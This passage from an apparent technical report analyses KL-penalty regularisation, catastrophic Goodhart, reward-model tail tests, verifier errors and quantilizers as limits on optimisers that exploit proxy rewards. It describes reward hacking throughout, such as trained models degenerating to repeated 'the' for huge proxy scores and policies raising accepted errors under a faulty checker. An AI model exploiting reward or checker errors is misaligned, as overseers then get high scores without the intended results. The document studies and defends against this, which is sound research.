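In economics, the divergence usually represents the cost of acquiring information. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) connects this idea to rational inattention, a theory that Christopher Sims introduced in 2003 and Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay later applied to choices among separate options. Here the baseline represents a person's prior beliefs, and λ is the price of information.

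Evans and Prokopenko also explain why a prior is needed. Suppose a commuter is indifferent between a car and a blue bus, and a red bus is added that differs from the blue one only in colour. A model that measures effort from a uniform distribution now gives each option a probability of one third, so the car's probability falls from one half to one third. A prior that gives the car one half and each bus a quarter avoids this problem.

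Gottwald and Braun place a 2002 model by Lars-Göran Mattsson and Jörgen Weibull in the same family. In that model, effort is the control a person exerts to make the intended choice reliably rather than by chance. Control engineers penalise pushing a system away from how it would move by itself. The economic models describe people, and researchers estimate λ from people's choices. Such an estimate measures how hard people find it to depart from habit, and gives no reason to think that an artificial optimiser would be safe at the same λ.

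The KL divergence also need not match the real cost of a computation. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, define a computation as a series of small shifts of probability from less likely options to more likely ones. Any function that increases with each shift can serve as a cost, and KL is one of many such functions. Most of the others drop the second assumption above, so splitting a decision into stages can lower its total cost. Splitting doesn't lower the cost under KL, and Gottwald and Braun suggest that KL may represent the minimum cost that any strategy must incur.

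The work needed to reach a given divergence depends on the procedure. Singling out one item among 1,000 equally likely ones takes 6.91 nats, or about 10 bits. A search that halves a sorted list needs about 10 comparisons, roughly one per bit, but checking an unsorted list one item at a time takes about 500 on average. Drawing from the baseline and keeping the best result takes even more work relative to its divergence. Mroueh proves that the best of n draws has a divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is 2.6 nats for 35 draws and 3.3 nats for 70, so doubling the work raises it by less than 0.7 nats. Caps on computing power and caps on divergence are therefore poor substitutes for each other.

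For safety, the more serious mismatch is between divergence and danger. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, object that the "distance" in a KL penalty has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is, how hard it is to supervise, or how surprising it is. In the five-plan example, the penalty on E would be the same if E were harmless. Divergence is a useful stand-in for danger only if harmful actions are also rare under the baseline. Farquhar and colleagues add that the right strength is hard to judge when the overseer cannot detect the harm.

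### Choosing the number

The simplest method is to fix λ in advance. The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the proxy, since multiplying every cost by 10 has the same effect as dividing λ by 10. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) dealt with this by rescaling the reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 on text from the baseline model. They then fixed λ at 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts.

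These weights are weaker than they may look. If the reward has a standard deviation of 1, the Gaussian rule with a weight of 0.1 puts the optimum's average reward ten standard deviations above the baseline average, at a KL divergence of 50 nats. No realistic sample of ordinary text could confirm that the reward stays normally distributed that far out, so the weight alone is little guide to where a fully optimised model would end up.

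A designer can do better by estimating the frontier before training. To do this, the designer draws many actions from the baseline, scores them, and reweights each one by exp(−C/λ) for a range of λ. Ziegler and colleagues did this for a small model rewarded for positive-sounding text. After two million training episodes, the model was still well short of the estimated optimum, though more training closed most of the gap. They could not extend the estimate to large divergences, because the texts that matter there almost never appear in a baseline sample.

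The same limitation affects the five plans. A sample of 100 actions will probably not contain plan E, and without E the estimated frontier gives a proxy cost of 4.92 at λ = 1, while the true value is 2.86. If a trained optimiser scores much better than the estimate from the sample, it is probably using actions that were not in the sample.

The solution at one strength also gives the solutions at others. Squaring the density ratios at λ = 2 and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 gives the exact solution at λ = 1. Plan E's ratio of 41.7 becomes about 1,740 before rescaling, and its probability becomes 42%, as in the table. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies this idea to language models one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, where it is only approximate. The method estimates how a model would behave under a slightly stronger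 or weaker penalty, uses the estimates to adjust the penalty weight for each training example, and then sets the general weight to the average of the adjusted weights.

#### Aiming at a divergence

In theory each λ produces one divergence, but that is true only of the exact optimum. Ziegler and colleagues found that training runs with the same weight and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the models hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust the weight. At each update the controller computes the relative error,

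e = (KL − target)/target,

limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies the weight by 1 + 0.1e. The weight can therefore change by at most 2% per update. The targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for positive text, in continuations of 24 tokens.

The human raters in these experiments judged only style, so Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. This purpose is unrelated to errors in the reward, and a target that suits it may be too loose or too tight for limiting harm.

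Later controllers are more elaborate. *Pixelis* (2026), a system that reasons about images, keeps the divergence per token between 0.10 and 0.20, with a target of 0.15. Its controller responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the change in the error. The settings are chosen to keep overshoot below 10%, which matters for a safety limit because the optimiser exceeds the limit for as long as an overshoot lasts. The target is per token, so a 200-token reply at 0.15 adds up to 30 nats.

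A hard budget leads to nearly the same procedure. In *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026), λ rises when the measured divergence is above the budget and falls when it is below. The exact update would need the divergence of the best policy at the current λ, which is not available, so the method uses the divergence of its current policy. A hard budget enforced this way can be exceeded for a while during training. To make it a strict limit, a designer has to measure the final divergence and reject any model that exceeds the budget.

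All of these controllers also weaken the penalty when the divergence is too low. If an optimiser has settled close to the baseline, perhaps because there was little to gain further out, they keep weakening the penalty until the optimiser moves. This is convenient for comparing models, but there is no safety reason to push an optimiser away from the baseline.

Some developers set λ = 0. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large training efforts from 2025 that improved language models' reasoning without a KL penalty. In one case, the developers argued that a large divergence is no problem if the reasoning gets better. The paper calls the KL limit a "last-resort hedge" because it restricts the damage a wrong proxy can do without correcting the proxy. On this view, the penalty should be weaker the more the designer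 trusts the proxy, so a checker that reliably recognises correct answers needs a smaller penalty than a model of human approval.

#### Aiming at a success rate

When the proxy only accepts or rejects, a designer can choose the success rate and calculate λ from it. If the baseline passes with probability a and the target is μ, Dymetman gives the conversion

1/λ = log[μ/(1 − μ)] + log[(1 − a)/a],

and the divergence it takes is

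KL = μ log(μ/a) + (1 − μ) log[(1 − μ)/(1 − a)].

To raise acceptance from 10% to 90%, both terms of the first formula equal log 9, so 1/λ is 4.39 and λ is about 0.23. The divergence is 1.98 − 0.22, or about 1.76 nats. The same target calls for very different weights when the baseline is stronger:

| Baseline acceptance | λ for 90% acceptance | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 | 1.76 |
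| 50% | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 90% | infinite | 0 |

Dymetman argues from such figures that the success rate is a more meaningful setting than λ. Using one λ for several baseline models mixes up how much success the designer wants with how good each model already was. For scores that can take more than two values, λ, expected score and divergence are still related in the same way, but there is generally no simple formula for the relationship.

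The conversion needs an estimate of a, and Dymetman suggests running the checker on a batch of baseline outputs to get one. An error in this estimate doesn't change the result drastically. If the true rate is 5% and the designer believes it is 10%, λ = 0.23 gives about 81% acceptance instead of 90%. The larger risk is that the checker accepts harmful outputs, because the 90% success rate counts them as successes.

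## What harm the limit rules out

The five-plan table lists the hidden harm of each plan. Real designers can't see this harm, but a limit on the KL divergence still restricts how far the average harm can move from its baseline value. The strength of this protection depends on what the designer can assume about the harm. Knowing the baseline probability of a disaster, or the worst possible harm, is enough for a numerical guarantee. If extreme harms are too common under the baseline, a KL limit may guarantee nothing.

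### A rare disaster

Suppose typical behaviour ends in disaster with probability a, and the optimiser's behaviour ends in disaster with probability b. Sort all actions into those that cause the disaster and those that do not. Merging actions into groups never increases a KL divergence (the data processing inequality), so the divergence between the two groupings is at most the full divergence:

b ln(b/a) + (1 − b) ln[(1 − b)/(1 − a)] ≤ KL(p‖p0).

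The left side increases as b rises above a. A KL budget K therefore sets a ceiling on b, namely the value that makes the left side equal to K. With a = 0.001 and K = ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the ceiling is about 0.165, since

0.165 ln(0.165/0.001) + 0.835 ln(0.835/0.999) ≈ 0.842 − 0.150 ≈ 0.69.

So a single bit of divergence is enough to turn a one-in-a-thousand disaster into a one-in-six disaster. Other combinations give these ceilings:

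| Baseline chance of disaster | K = 0.1 nats | K = 0.69 nats | K = 3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 16.5% | 53% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 6.8% | 26% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 4.2% | 17% |

Making the disaster rarer under the baseline lowers the ceiling only slowly, because the divergence depends on the logarithm of a. At 0.69 nats, making it a million times rarer lowers the ceiling only by a factor of four. A rough version of the bound is that b is at most (K + ln 2)/ln(1/a). With a cap on the density ratio, which is how quantilizers work, the ceiling would fall in proportion to a.

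A designer can also start from an acceptable risk and work back to the budget or the baseline probability. To keep a disaster with a baseline probability of one in a thousand below 1%, the budget can be at most about 0.014 nats, which by the Gaussian rule allows a proxy gain of only 0.17 standard deviations. With a budget of 0.69 nats, keeping the disaster below 1% would require a baseline probability of at most about 3 × 10⁻³³, which no test could confirm. In both calculations, a must be the disaster's probability under the baseline used in the penalty, not under the behaviour that baseline imitates.

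The optimiser reaches the ceiling only if it makes every disastrous action more likely by one common factor and every other action less likely by another. The proxy rewards this when it gives all the disasters the same excellent score and all the other actions one lower score. In less extreme cases, the true figure is below the ceiling.

### Harm with a maximum

Often nobody knows the probability of a disaster, but the harm has a largest possible value. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a short derivation for this case. Let the unmeasured quantity lie in an interval of width M. Moving an amount δ of probability from some actions to others changes its average by at most Mδ. The amount that moves is the total variation distance between p and p0, and Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to √(KL/2). The average therefore changes by at most

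M√(KL/2).

This bound gives no information once the divergence reaches 2 nats, because it then allows a change of M, the full width of the interval. If the proxy reward and the true reward both lie between 0 and 1, their difference lies between −1 and 1, so M is 2. The bound can then become uninformative at only 0.5 nats, where it allows the largest possible overestimate if the proxy is right on average under the baseline. Ziegler and colleagues used targets of 6 and 10 nats, which are far too large for the bound to be informative.

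The five plans, where harm runs from 0 to 1,000, show how loose both bounds can be.

| λ | Divergence (nats) | Actual expected harm | Ceiling from E's baseline chance | Ceiling from Pinsker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08 | 5 | 32 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 42 | 152 | 559 |
| 1 | 3.17 | 418 | 558 | no limit below 1,000 |

The Pinsker ceiling is higher because it allows for harm spread over common actions as well as rare ones. If we know that the harm comes only from something that happens one time in a thousand, the ceiling here falls by a factor of between three and six.

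A larger divergence permits more harm but does not necessarily cause it. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, where the proxy wrongly gives the second a score of 1. Changing the probabilities to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 produces a divergence of 0.28 nats, but lowers the proxy's average overestimate from 0.33 to 0.15 because the second output becomes less likely. Changing them instead to 0.33, 0.4 and 0.27 produces a divergence of only 0.013 nats, but raises the average overestimate to 0.4.

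### Unlimited errors with light tails

Many errors have no known maximum. Mroueh points out that most reward models end in a linear layer that can output any number, so their design doesn't bound the score. Trading losses have no obvious limit either.

A guarantee is still possible if extreme values are rare enough. The Donsker–Varadhan formula, rearranged, gives for any quantity h and any number s above zero

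E_p[h] − E_p0[h] ≤ [KL(p‖p0) + ψ(s)]/s,

where ψ(s) is the logarithm of the baseline average of exp(s(h − E_p0[h])). If h has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then ψ(s) = s²σ²/2, and the best choice of s gives a limit of σ√(2 KL). This is the bound that Mroueh proves for the proxy's gain, but nothing in the derivation requires h to be the proxy. If the hidden harm has a normal distribution under the baseline, a divergence of 0.02 nats lets its average rise by at most 0.2 standard deviations, however wrong the proxy is.

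Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A quantity is light-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls at least as fast as some exponential. For a light-tailed quantity, any limit on the divergence also limits the average, and the largest possible shift in the average goes to zero as the divergence does.

The same paper also proves a more favourable result. It splits the proxy reward U, which is −C in cost form, into true value V plus error X. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no maximum, the average true value under the best policy grows without limit as λ falls to zero. Since exp(U/λ) equals exp(V/λ) times exp(X/λ), the tilt acts on value and error separately, so V has the same distribution as it would under a perfect proxy at the same λ. The error adds to the divergence without lowering the average true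 value. If both are normal with standard deviation 1, then at λ = 1 each average rises by 1, and the divergence is 1 nat, half of it due to the error.

The theorem applies only if an optimum exists at every λ. This condition fails when the reward's tail falls only as fast as an exponential, as the earlier example with exponentially distributed rewards showed, so letting λ go to zero makes sense only for tails that fall faster.

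### Catastrophic Goodhart

With heavy tails the guarantee disappears. Let the error follow a Pareto distribution with P(X > t) = t⁻² for t of at least 1. Its average is 2, and the average of the values above t is 2t. Now take an optimiser that behaves like the baseline except that it raises the probability of X > t from t⁻² to 5/t, scaling all the actions in that group equally. The group then contributes (5/t) × 2t = 10 to the average error, whatever t is. The two-group formula gives the divergence:

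| t | Baseline chance of X > t | New chance | Rise in average error | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 9.9 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.5% | 10.0 | 0.04 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.005% | 10.0 | 0.0006 |

With the Pareto distribution, the same gain requires less divergence the further out the optimiser goes. The divergence is roughly (5/t) ln[1/P(X > t)], so whether it rises or falls with t depends on how fast the logarithm grows compared with t. For a standard normal distribution the logarithm is about t²/2, and the divergence increases with t. For an exponential distribution with mean 1 it equals t, and the divergence stays close to 5 nats. For the Pareto distribution it is 2 ln t, which grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

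The gain can exceed 10. If the optimiser instead raises the event's probability to 1/√t, the average error rises by about 2,000 at t = 1,000,000, with a divergence of 0.02 nats, and by about 200,000 at t = 10¹⁰, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that the same is possible for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average: for any target and any divergence above zero, some distribution within that divergence has an average above the target.

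A KL limit can also fail when the variance is finite, unlike that of this Pareto distribution. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study tails of the form exp(−t^θ), for which this happens when θ is below 1. Take θ = 1/2 and t = 10,000. The baseline chance of exceeding t is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so no sample of practical size would contain such a value. Yet raising that chance to 5/t adds about 5 to the average with a KL divergence of only 0.046 nats.

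This is also why the tilted distribution breaks down. For a proxy reward with the Pareto distribution above,

Z = ∫ 2x⁻³ exp(x/λ) dx,

with the integral running from 1 upwards. The exponential eventually outgrows any power of x, so Z is infinite at every λ. The penalised problem then has no best distribution. The shift at t = 1,000,000 improves on the baseline by about 2,000 − 0.02λ, and a larger t improves on it by more. Increasing λ postpones the problem to a larger t but never removes it, and a hard budget leaves the attainable reward just as unlimited.

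The divergence is so small that the optimiser's behaviour has hardly changed, and if the true value is light-tailed, its average can shift only slightly. The proxy reward can therefore go to infinity while the true value ends up no higher than the baseline's, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. Despite the name, the theorem shows only that optimisation achieves nothing. Whether anyone comes to harm depends on the tail of the harm's distribution. Light-tailed harm stays close to its baseline average under these policies, but if the harm grows in proportion to X, its average also rises without limit.

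The result also applies to language models, which write text one token at a time and receive a score for the finished text. Kwa and colleagues show that any reweighting of finished texts by their scores corresponds to some rule for choosing tokens, so the low-divergence policies exist for these models too.

The same failure can occur with limits other than KL divergence. Suppose an agent picks at random among baseline actions whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as in the accept-or-reject case, and the threshold keeps rising. If value and error are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, the average true value returns to its baseline level. A huge score is then far more likely to come from one huge error than from a good action, so a high score stops being evidence of value. If the error's tail instead falls faster than every exponential, and the value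 has no maximum, the average true value rises without limit.

### When value and error depend on each other

The optimistic results assume independence, and Kwa and colleagues concede that real reward models seem to violate it. They also show that a weaker assumption, that the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of value, is not enough. In their counterexample, the true value V has a standard normal distribution. The proxy adds a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. As the threshold on the proxy rises, the average true value of the actions that pass goes to zero, because only mediocre actions have errors big enough to reach the highest scores.

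El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what dependence does to each. If value and error are jointly normal with variances v and w and covariance c, the average value among actions scoring above a high threshold m is about

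m(v + c)/(v + w + 2c).

With v = 4, w = 1 and no covariance, this is 0.8m. The theorem requires the value to vary more than the error, which keeps v + c positive, so the value keeps growing with the threshold. Without this requirement, we could have v = 1, w = 4 and c = −1.5. The expression would then be −0.25m, and a higher score would mean a worse result even though every tail is light.

Their heavy-tailed example has a worse outcome. The value has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and large errors tend to accompany small values. When the probability of an error above t is t⁻², actions that score above 10 have an average value of about 0.01, and this average approaches zero, the lowest possible value, as the threshold rises. In this family a lighter tail makes the value fall faster, so the damage does not depend only on how heavy the tail is.

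Dependence between error and value could also explain why experiments on language models find overoptimisation even though reward models look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the texts with the largest errors also tend to have low value, perhaps because they trigger features of the reward model that people dislike.

### Tail tests on reward models

Some of the evidence that reward models look light-tailed comes from tests Kwa and colleagues ran in 2024 on two open models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also had the chat model Llama 2 7B write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, and scored those with Starling. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which estimates how heavy a tail is from the largest values in a sample.

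Pythia's scores on random tokens were close to normally distributed, and so were Starling's on the text from Llama. Starling's scores on random tokens had heavier tails than a normal distribution, but the tests were inconclusive about whether they were heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The result on Llama's text matters more because a chat model is a far more realistic baseline than random tokens.

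Sampling cannot reach the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for high-scoring sequences, using a method designed to find inputs that defeat a model's safeguards. The best sequence scored 2.24 on Starling, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and an average reward only about 0.026 higher than Llama's. Keeping the best of every 600,000 ordinary Llama outputs would give about the same divergence and raise the average reward far more. The search therefore found no sequences like those in the Pareto example, which greatly raise the average reward while adding little divergence.

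This is good evidence against tails heavy enough to show up in 16,000 samples, but weaker evidence about tails that would show up only in larger samples. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The tests also measured the reward rather than the error. A light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error, since two heavy tails would otherwise have to cancel, but does not prove it. A model with a limited context can write only finitely many texts, so its reward has a maximum and Z is finite, but the theorems still matter in practice when that maximum is enormous.

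Later work mostly agrees. Zhang and colleagues report that common open reward models look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) applied a Hill estimate to 1,024 responses for each of 500 prompts and found tails ranging from light to heavy. But its scores run from 0 to 1, and "heavy" there means that many responses score close to the maximum. Such a tail cannot produce catastrophic Goodhart. The results do show that the distribution of scores varies a great deal between prompts, which a test on pooled samples can miss.

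Researchers have seen this failure only when they created the heavy tails themselves. Kwa and colleagues drew N pairs of true values and errors from known distributions and kept the pair with the highest sum. With normal errors, the true value rose steadily up to N = 65,536. With errors from lognormal or Student's t distributions, it rose and then declined in all six combinations tested. In five of them, the decline began at an N between about 100 and 1,000, which corresponds to a KL divergence of roughly 4 to 6 nats. With errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, selection never raised the true value.

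They also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on a reward with an added error that grew steeply with the number of times "the" appeared. A controller adjusted the penalty to aim for a fixed divergence. Midway through training, the text was readable but used "the" more than usual. By the end, the outputs were mostly "the", and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. The reward seems to have outweighed the penalty here, whereas the theorem's low-divergence policies would write ordinary text almost all the time.

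Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model on reward scores raised to the power of 6, 8 or 10, keeping their signs. At a power of 8, a score of 3 becomes 6,561 and a score of 1 stays the same. They used the score from a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the true objective. Under a KL penalty, this score rose and then collapsed as the divergence grew. Under Rényi divergences of order 2 to 10, which penalise large density ratios more heavily, it mostly rose and levelled off. Raising the scores to a power also makes rewards larger relative to the penalty weight, which stayed at 1, so the KL runs combine a heavier tail with a relatively weaker penalty.

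In a second experiment, the policy could send a reward model raw token codes that did not have to form sensible text. Training under a KL penalty produced a heavy upper tail of rewards without any transformation, and the independent score again rose and then fell. This tail was observed in the trained policy, while the theorems concern the baseline. Still, a test on ordinary text before training may miss errors that an optimiser will later find.

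Kwa and colleagues caution that their theorem shows only that bad low-divergence policies exist, and that training may never find them. Under a fixed penalty weight, they think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow, perhaps along with the true value. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL budget. In their toy model, the optimiser can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error, and how severe the exploited errors are. Once exploits bring in most of the reward, the optimiser loses little reward by lowering the quality of its ordinary answers, and it can use the divergence this frees for more extreme exploits. They therefore expect the true value to end up near the baseline's.

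### Bounding the reward

The direct remedy is to bound the proxy reward. If it lies between 0 and B, Z is finite at every λ. The exact optimum scores at least as well as the baseline on the penalised objective, so its penalty λ KL is no larger than its gain in reward, which is at most B. The divergence is therefore at most B/λ. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for language models in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. The formula for p* also limits every density ratio to exp(B/λ). With B = 1 and λ = 0.5, no action becomes more than 7.4 times as likely as under the baseline, so a one-in-a-thousand disaster stays below 0.74%. At λ = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, which gives no useful limit on the probability of the same disaster.

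Bounding the reward is a disadvantage when large values are real, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with clipped rewards has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. Clipping is safer where the exact size of the score matters little, as in Atari games, where researchers routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

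A bounded reward can also be wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study training with a checker that gives a reward of 1 to accepted answers and 0 to the rest, and that accepts every correct answer along with some incorrect ones. In the exact penalised solution, all accepted answers to a question keep their baseline odds relative to one another. If 10% of the baseline's answers are accepted and a fifth of those are wrong, raising acceptance to 90% raises correct answers from 8% to 72% and accepted errors from 2% to 18%.

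A trained network need not preserve those odds, because an update that favours one accepted answer also changes the probability of others. Moya and colleagues derive the conditions under which acceptance rises while correctness falls, and they observed this in a language model. They also prove that no correction based only on the checker's verdicts, including a regularisation penalty, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. If the correct and incorrect answers among those accepted were swapped, the training record would not change, but an update that had reduced errors would reduce correct answers instead. Their own correction uses audits, which reveal whether some of the accepted answers are correct. In their experiments, it reduced accepted errors and increased correctness.

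## Capping each action's probability: quantilizers

A KL limit restricts the average of the log density ratio, so a rare action can still become far more likely. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 as a safer alternative to a pure maximiser, restricts the largest density ratio instead. If typical behaviour ends in disaster one time in a thousand, a quantilizer that samples from the best tenth of typical behaviour ends in disaster at most one time in a hundred, because no action becomes more than ten times as likely. This bound holds for any kind of disaster, including one nobody has thought of.

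### The definition

A q-quantilizer (0 < q ≤ 1) ranks the baseline's actions by the proxy and samples from the top fraction q of the baseline distribution. At q = 1, it is the same as the baseline. As q approaches 0, it gets closer to always choosing the highest-ranked action that the baseline ever takes.

To construct a quantilizer, we list the actions from lowest proxy cost to highest, then go down the list giving each action the probability p0(x)/q until the total reaches 1. The action at the cut-off gets only what is left, and every action below it gets zero. With the five plans and q = 0.1, plan E gets 0.01 and plan D gets 0.49. Plan C's full share would be 1.5, so it gets the remaining 0.5.

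Several actions may tie at the cut-off. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) follows Taylor in ordering tied actions arbitrarily. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) instead divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their baseline probabilities.

When answers tie on proxy cost, a quantilizer can choose among them in an arbitrary order or share probability among them in proportion to the baseline. Both methods give the same expected proxy cost and keep every density ratio at or below 1/q, but the resulting behaviour can differ a lot. Suppose half the baseline's answers pass a checker and q is 0.1. With an arbitrary order, the quantilizer may use only a fifth of the passing answers, each ten times as often as the baseline does. With proportional sharing, it uses all of them, each twice as often.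 Proportional sharing is the safer convention because the checker's results give no reason to favour some passing answers over others.

### The guarantee and its optimality

Let H be any hidden harm that is never negative. Then

E_p[H] = Σ p0(x) × [p(x)/p0(x)] × H(x) ≤ (1/q) E_p0[H],

because no density ratio exceeds 1/q and no term in the sum is negative. So, as MIRI puts it in describing Taylor's result, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the baseline's expected harm and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

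The proof requires only that H have a finite average under the baseline, so it holds even if H is unbounded and heavy-tailed. In the earlier Pareto example, the average error was 2 under the baseline and could grow without limit under any KL budget above zero. A 0.5-quantilizer keeps it at 4 or less. If the baseline has a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, a 0.5-quantilizer raises that chance to at most two in a billion, while a KL budget of ln 2 allows it to reach 4.2%.

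Taylor's other theorem is that no rule with the same guarantee does better on the proxy. Suppose some distribution p keeps expected harm within 1/q times the baseline's for every non-negative H. It must do so for a harm of 1 on a single action x and 0 everywhere else. For that H the expected harm is p(x) under p and p0(x) under the baseline, so

p(x) ≤ p0(x)/q.

This holds for every x, so any rule with the guarantee has to keep every action's probability within its cap. If p gives some probability to an action while a better-scoring one is below its cap, moving a little probability to the better action lowers the expected proxy cost. No such move remains once the best actions are all at their caps, and that distribution is the quantilizer.

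Because of the cap, the rule also has to be random. An agent that always takes the same action x has a density ratio of 1/p0(x), which is very large if there are many possible actions. Carey points out that with a continuum of actions, each action has probability zero under the baseline. In that case, a rule that picks one action by weighing its score against its resemblance to human demonstrations has no guarantee.

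MIRI also considers an agent that settles for any action that is good enough. Such an agent might build a maximiser to do the work, since that would get a good enough result. A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the baseline to build one.

### A derivation from the proxy's average error

Taylor later reached the same rule by looking for the distribution with the best guaranteed true cost when the designer knows only that the proxy cost C is wrong by at most k on average under the baseline. If the true cost is C + H, this assumption is E_p0[|H|] ≤ k.

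Imagine an opponent who sees p and then chooses H. The opponent never makes H negative, because that would use up part of the allowance k and lower the cost. Each unit of harm placed on action x uses p0(x) of the allowance and adds p(x) to the expected cost. The opponent therefore puts all the harm on the action with the highest density ratio, and the designer's worst case is

E_p[C] + k × max p(x)/p0(x).

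This has the same form as the KL-penalised objective, except that the largest density ratio has replaced the average log ratio and k has replaced λ. For any given largest ratio 1/q, the best p is the q-quantilizer, so it remains only to choose q. For the five plans, the answer depends on k as follows:

| Average proxy error k under the baseline | Best q | Expected proxy cost |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.004 | 0.001 (always plan E) | 0 |
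| 0.004 to 0.104 | 0.05 | 3.92 |
| 0.104 to 0.504 | 0.2 | 5.48 |
| 0.504 to 1.504 | 0.5 | 6.99 |
| above 1.504 | 1 (the baseline) | 8.50 |

The true value of k in this example is 1, so the designer should choose q = 0.5. The guaranteed true cost is then 6.99 + 1/0.5 = 8.99, which is better than the baseline's 9.50, a result that no value of λ achieved.

When the agent chooses among many rare actions instead of five plans, q should never reach zero. The term k/q doubles each time q halves, and the proxy score can't keep growing that fast if its baseline average is finite. The derivation also allows the agent to do nothing, which it should do if the guaranteed result at the best q is worse than not acting.

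The advantage of k over λ is that a person could try to measure k by auditing a sample of baseline actions and averaging their errors. But k is hard to measure in just the cases that matter. Here all of k comes from plan E, which a sample of 100 actions would probably miss, and the measured error would then be zero.

### Comparison at ln 2 nats

The 0.5-quantilizer over the five plans drops plan A and doubles the probability of each of the other four, so its divergence from the baseline is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The tilted distribution has the same divergence when λ is about 1.91.

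| Plan | Baseline | Tilted | Density ratio | 0.5-quantilizer | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.128 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.220 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 2 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.313 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 2 |
| D | 0.049 | 0.291 | 5.9 | 0.098 | 2 |
| E | 0.001 | 0.048 | 48 | 0.002 | 2 |
| Expected proxy cost | 8.50 | 6.08 | | 6.99 | |
| Expected hidden harm | 1 | 48 | | 2 | |

The tilted distribution's proxy cost is 0.91 lower, and no distribution with the same divergence can have a lower one, but it causes 46 more units of harm. Making plan E 48 times as likely adds only 0.048 × ln 48, or 0.19 nats, to the divergence, about a quarter of the total, because the optimiser still picks E less than 5% of the time.

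For the same harm, the quantilizer has a lower expected proxy cost than a tilted distribution. A tilted distribution that exactly doubles the probability of plan E needs a λ of about 12 and has an expected proxy cost of 8.21, compared with 6.99 for the quantilizer.

A cap on the density ratio implies a limit on the divergence, since an average can't exceed a maximum: a q-quantilizer is never more than −ln q nats from the baseline. The reverse doesn't hold. (The largest log ratio is itself a divergence, the one of infinite order in the Rényi family.)

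The quantilizer has the better worst case, but it is not always safer. If plan B were the harmful one, the quantilizer would double the harm, while the tilted distribution would reduce it by about a quarter. The five-plan table is close to the worst case because it puts all the harm on the rarest and best-scoring plan.

Unlike the tilted distribution, a quantilizer uses only the ranking of the actions, not the sizes of their proxy costs. When an error gave plan E a proxy cost of −20, the tilted distribution at λ = 2 chose it 99.9% of the time, but the 0.5-quantilizer still chooses it only 0.2% of the time. Ignoring these sizes is a weakness when there is little to gain. If all the proxy costs are divided by 100, the quantilizer still doubles the chance of plan E, even though the saving is now only 0.015.

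#### Where the two rules agree

When the proxy only accepts or rejects actions, the KL penalty and the quantilizer can give identical behaviour. Let a be the baseline's acceptance rate. As λ falls to zero, the tilted distribution approaches the quantilizer with q = a, which keeps only the accepted actions and makes each one 1/a times as likely as under the baseline.

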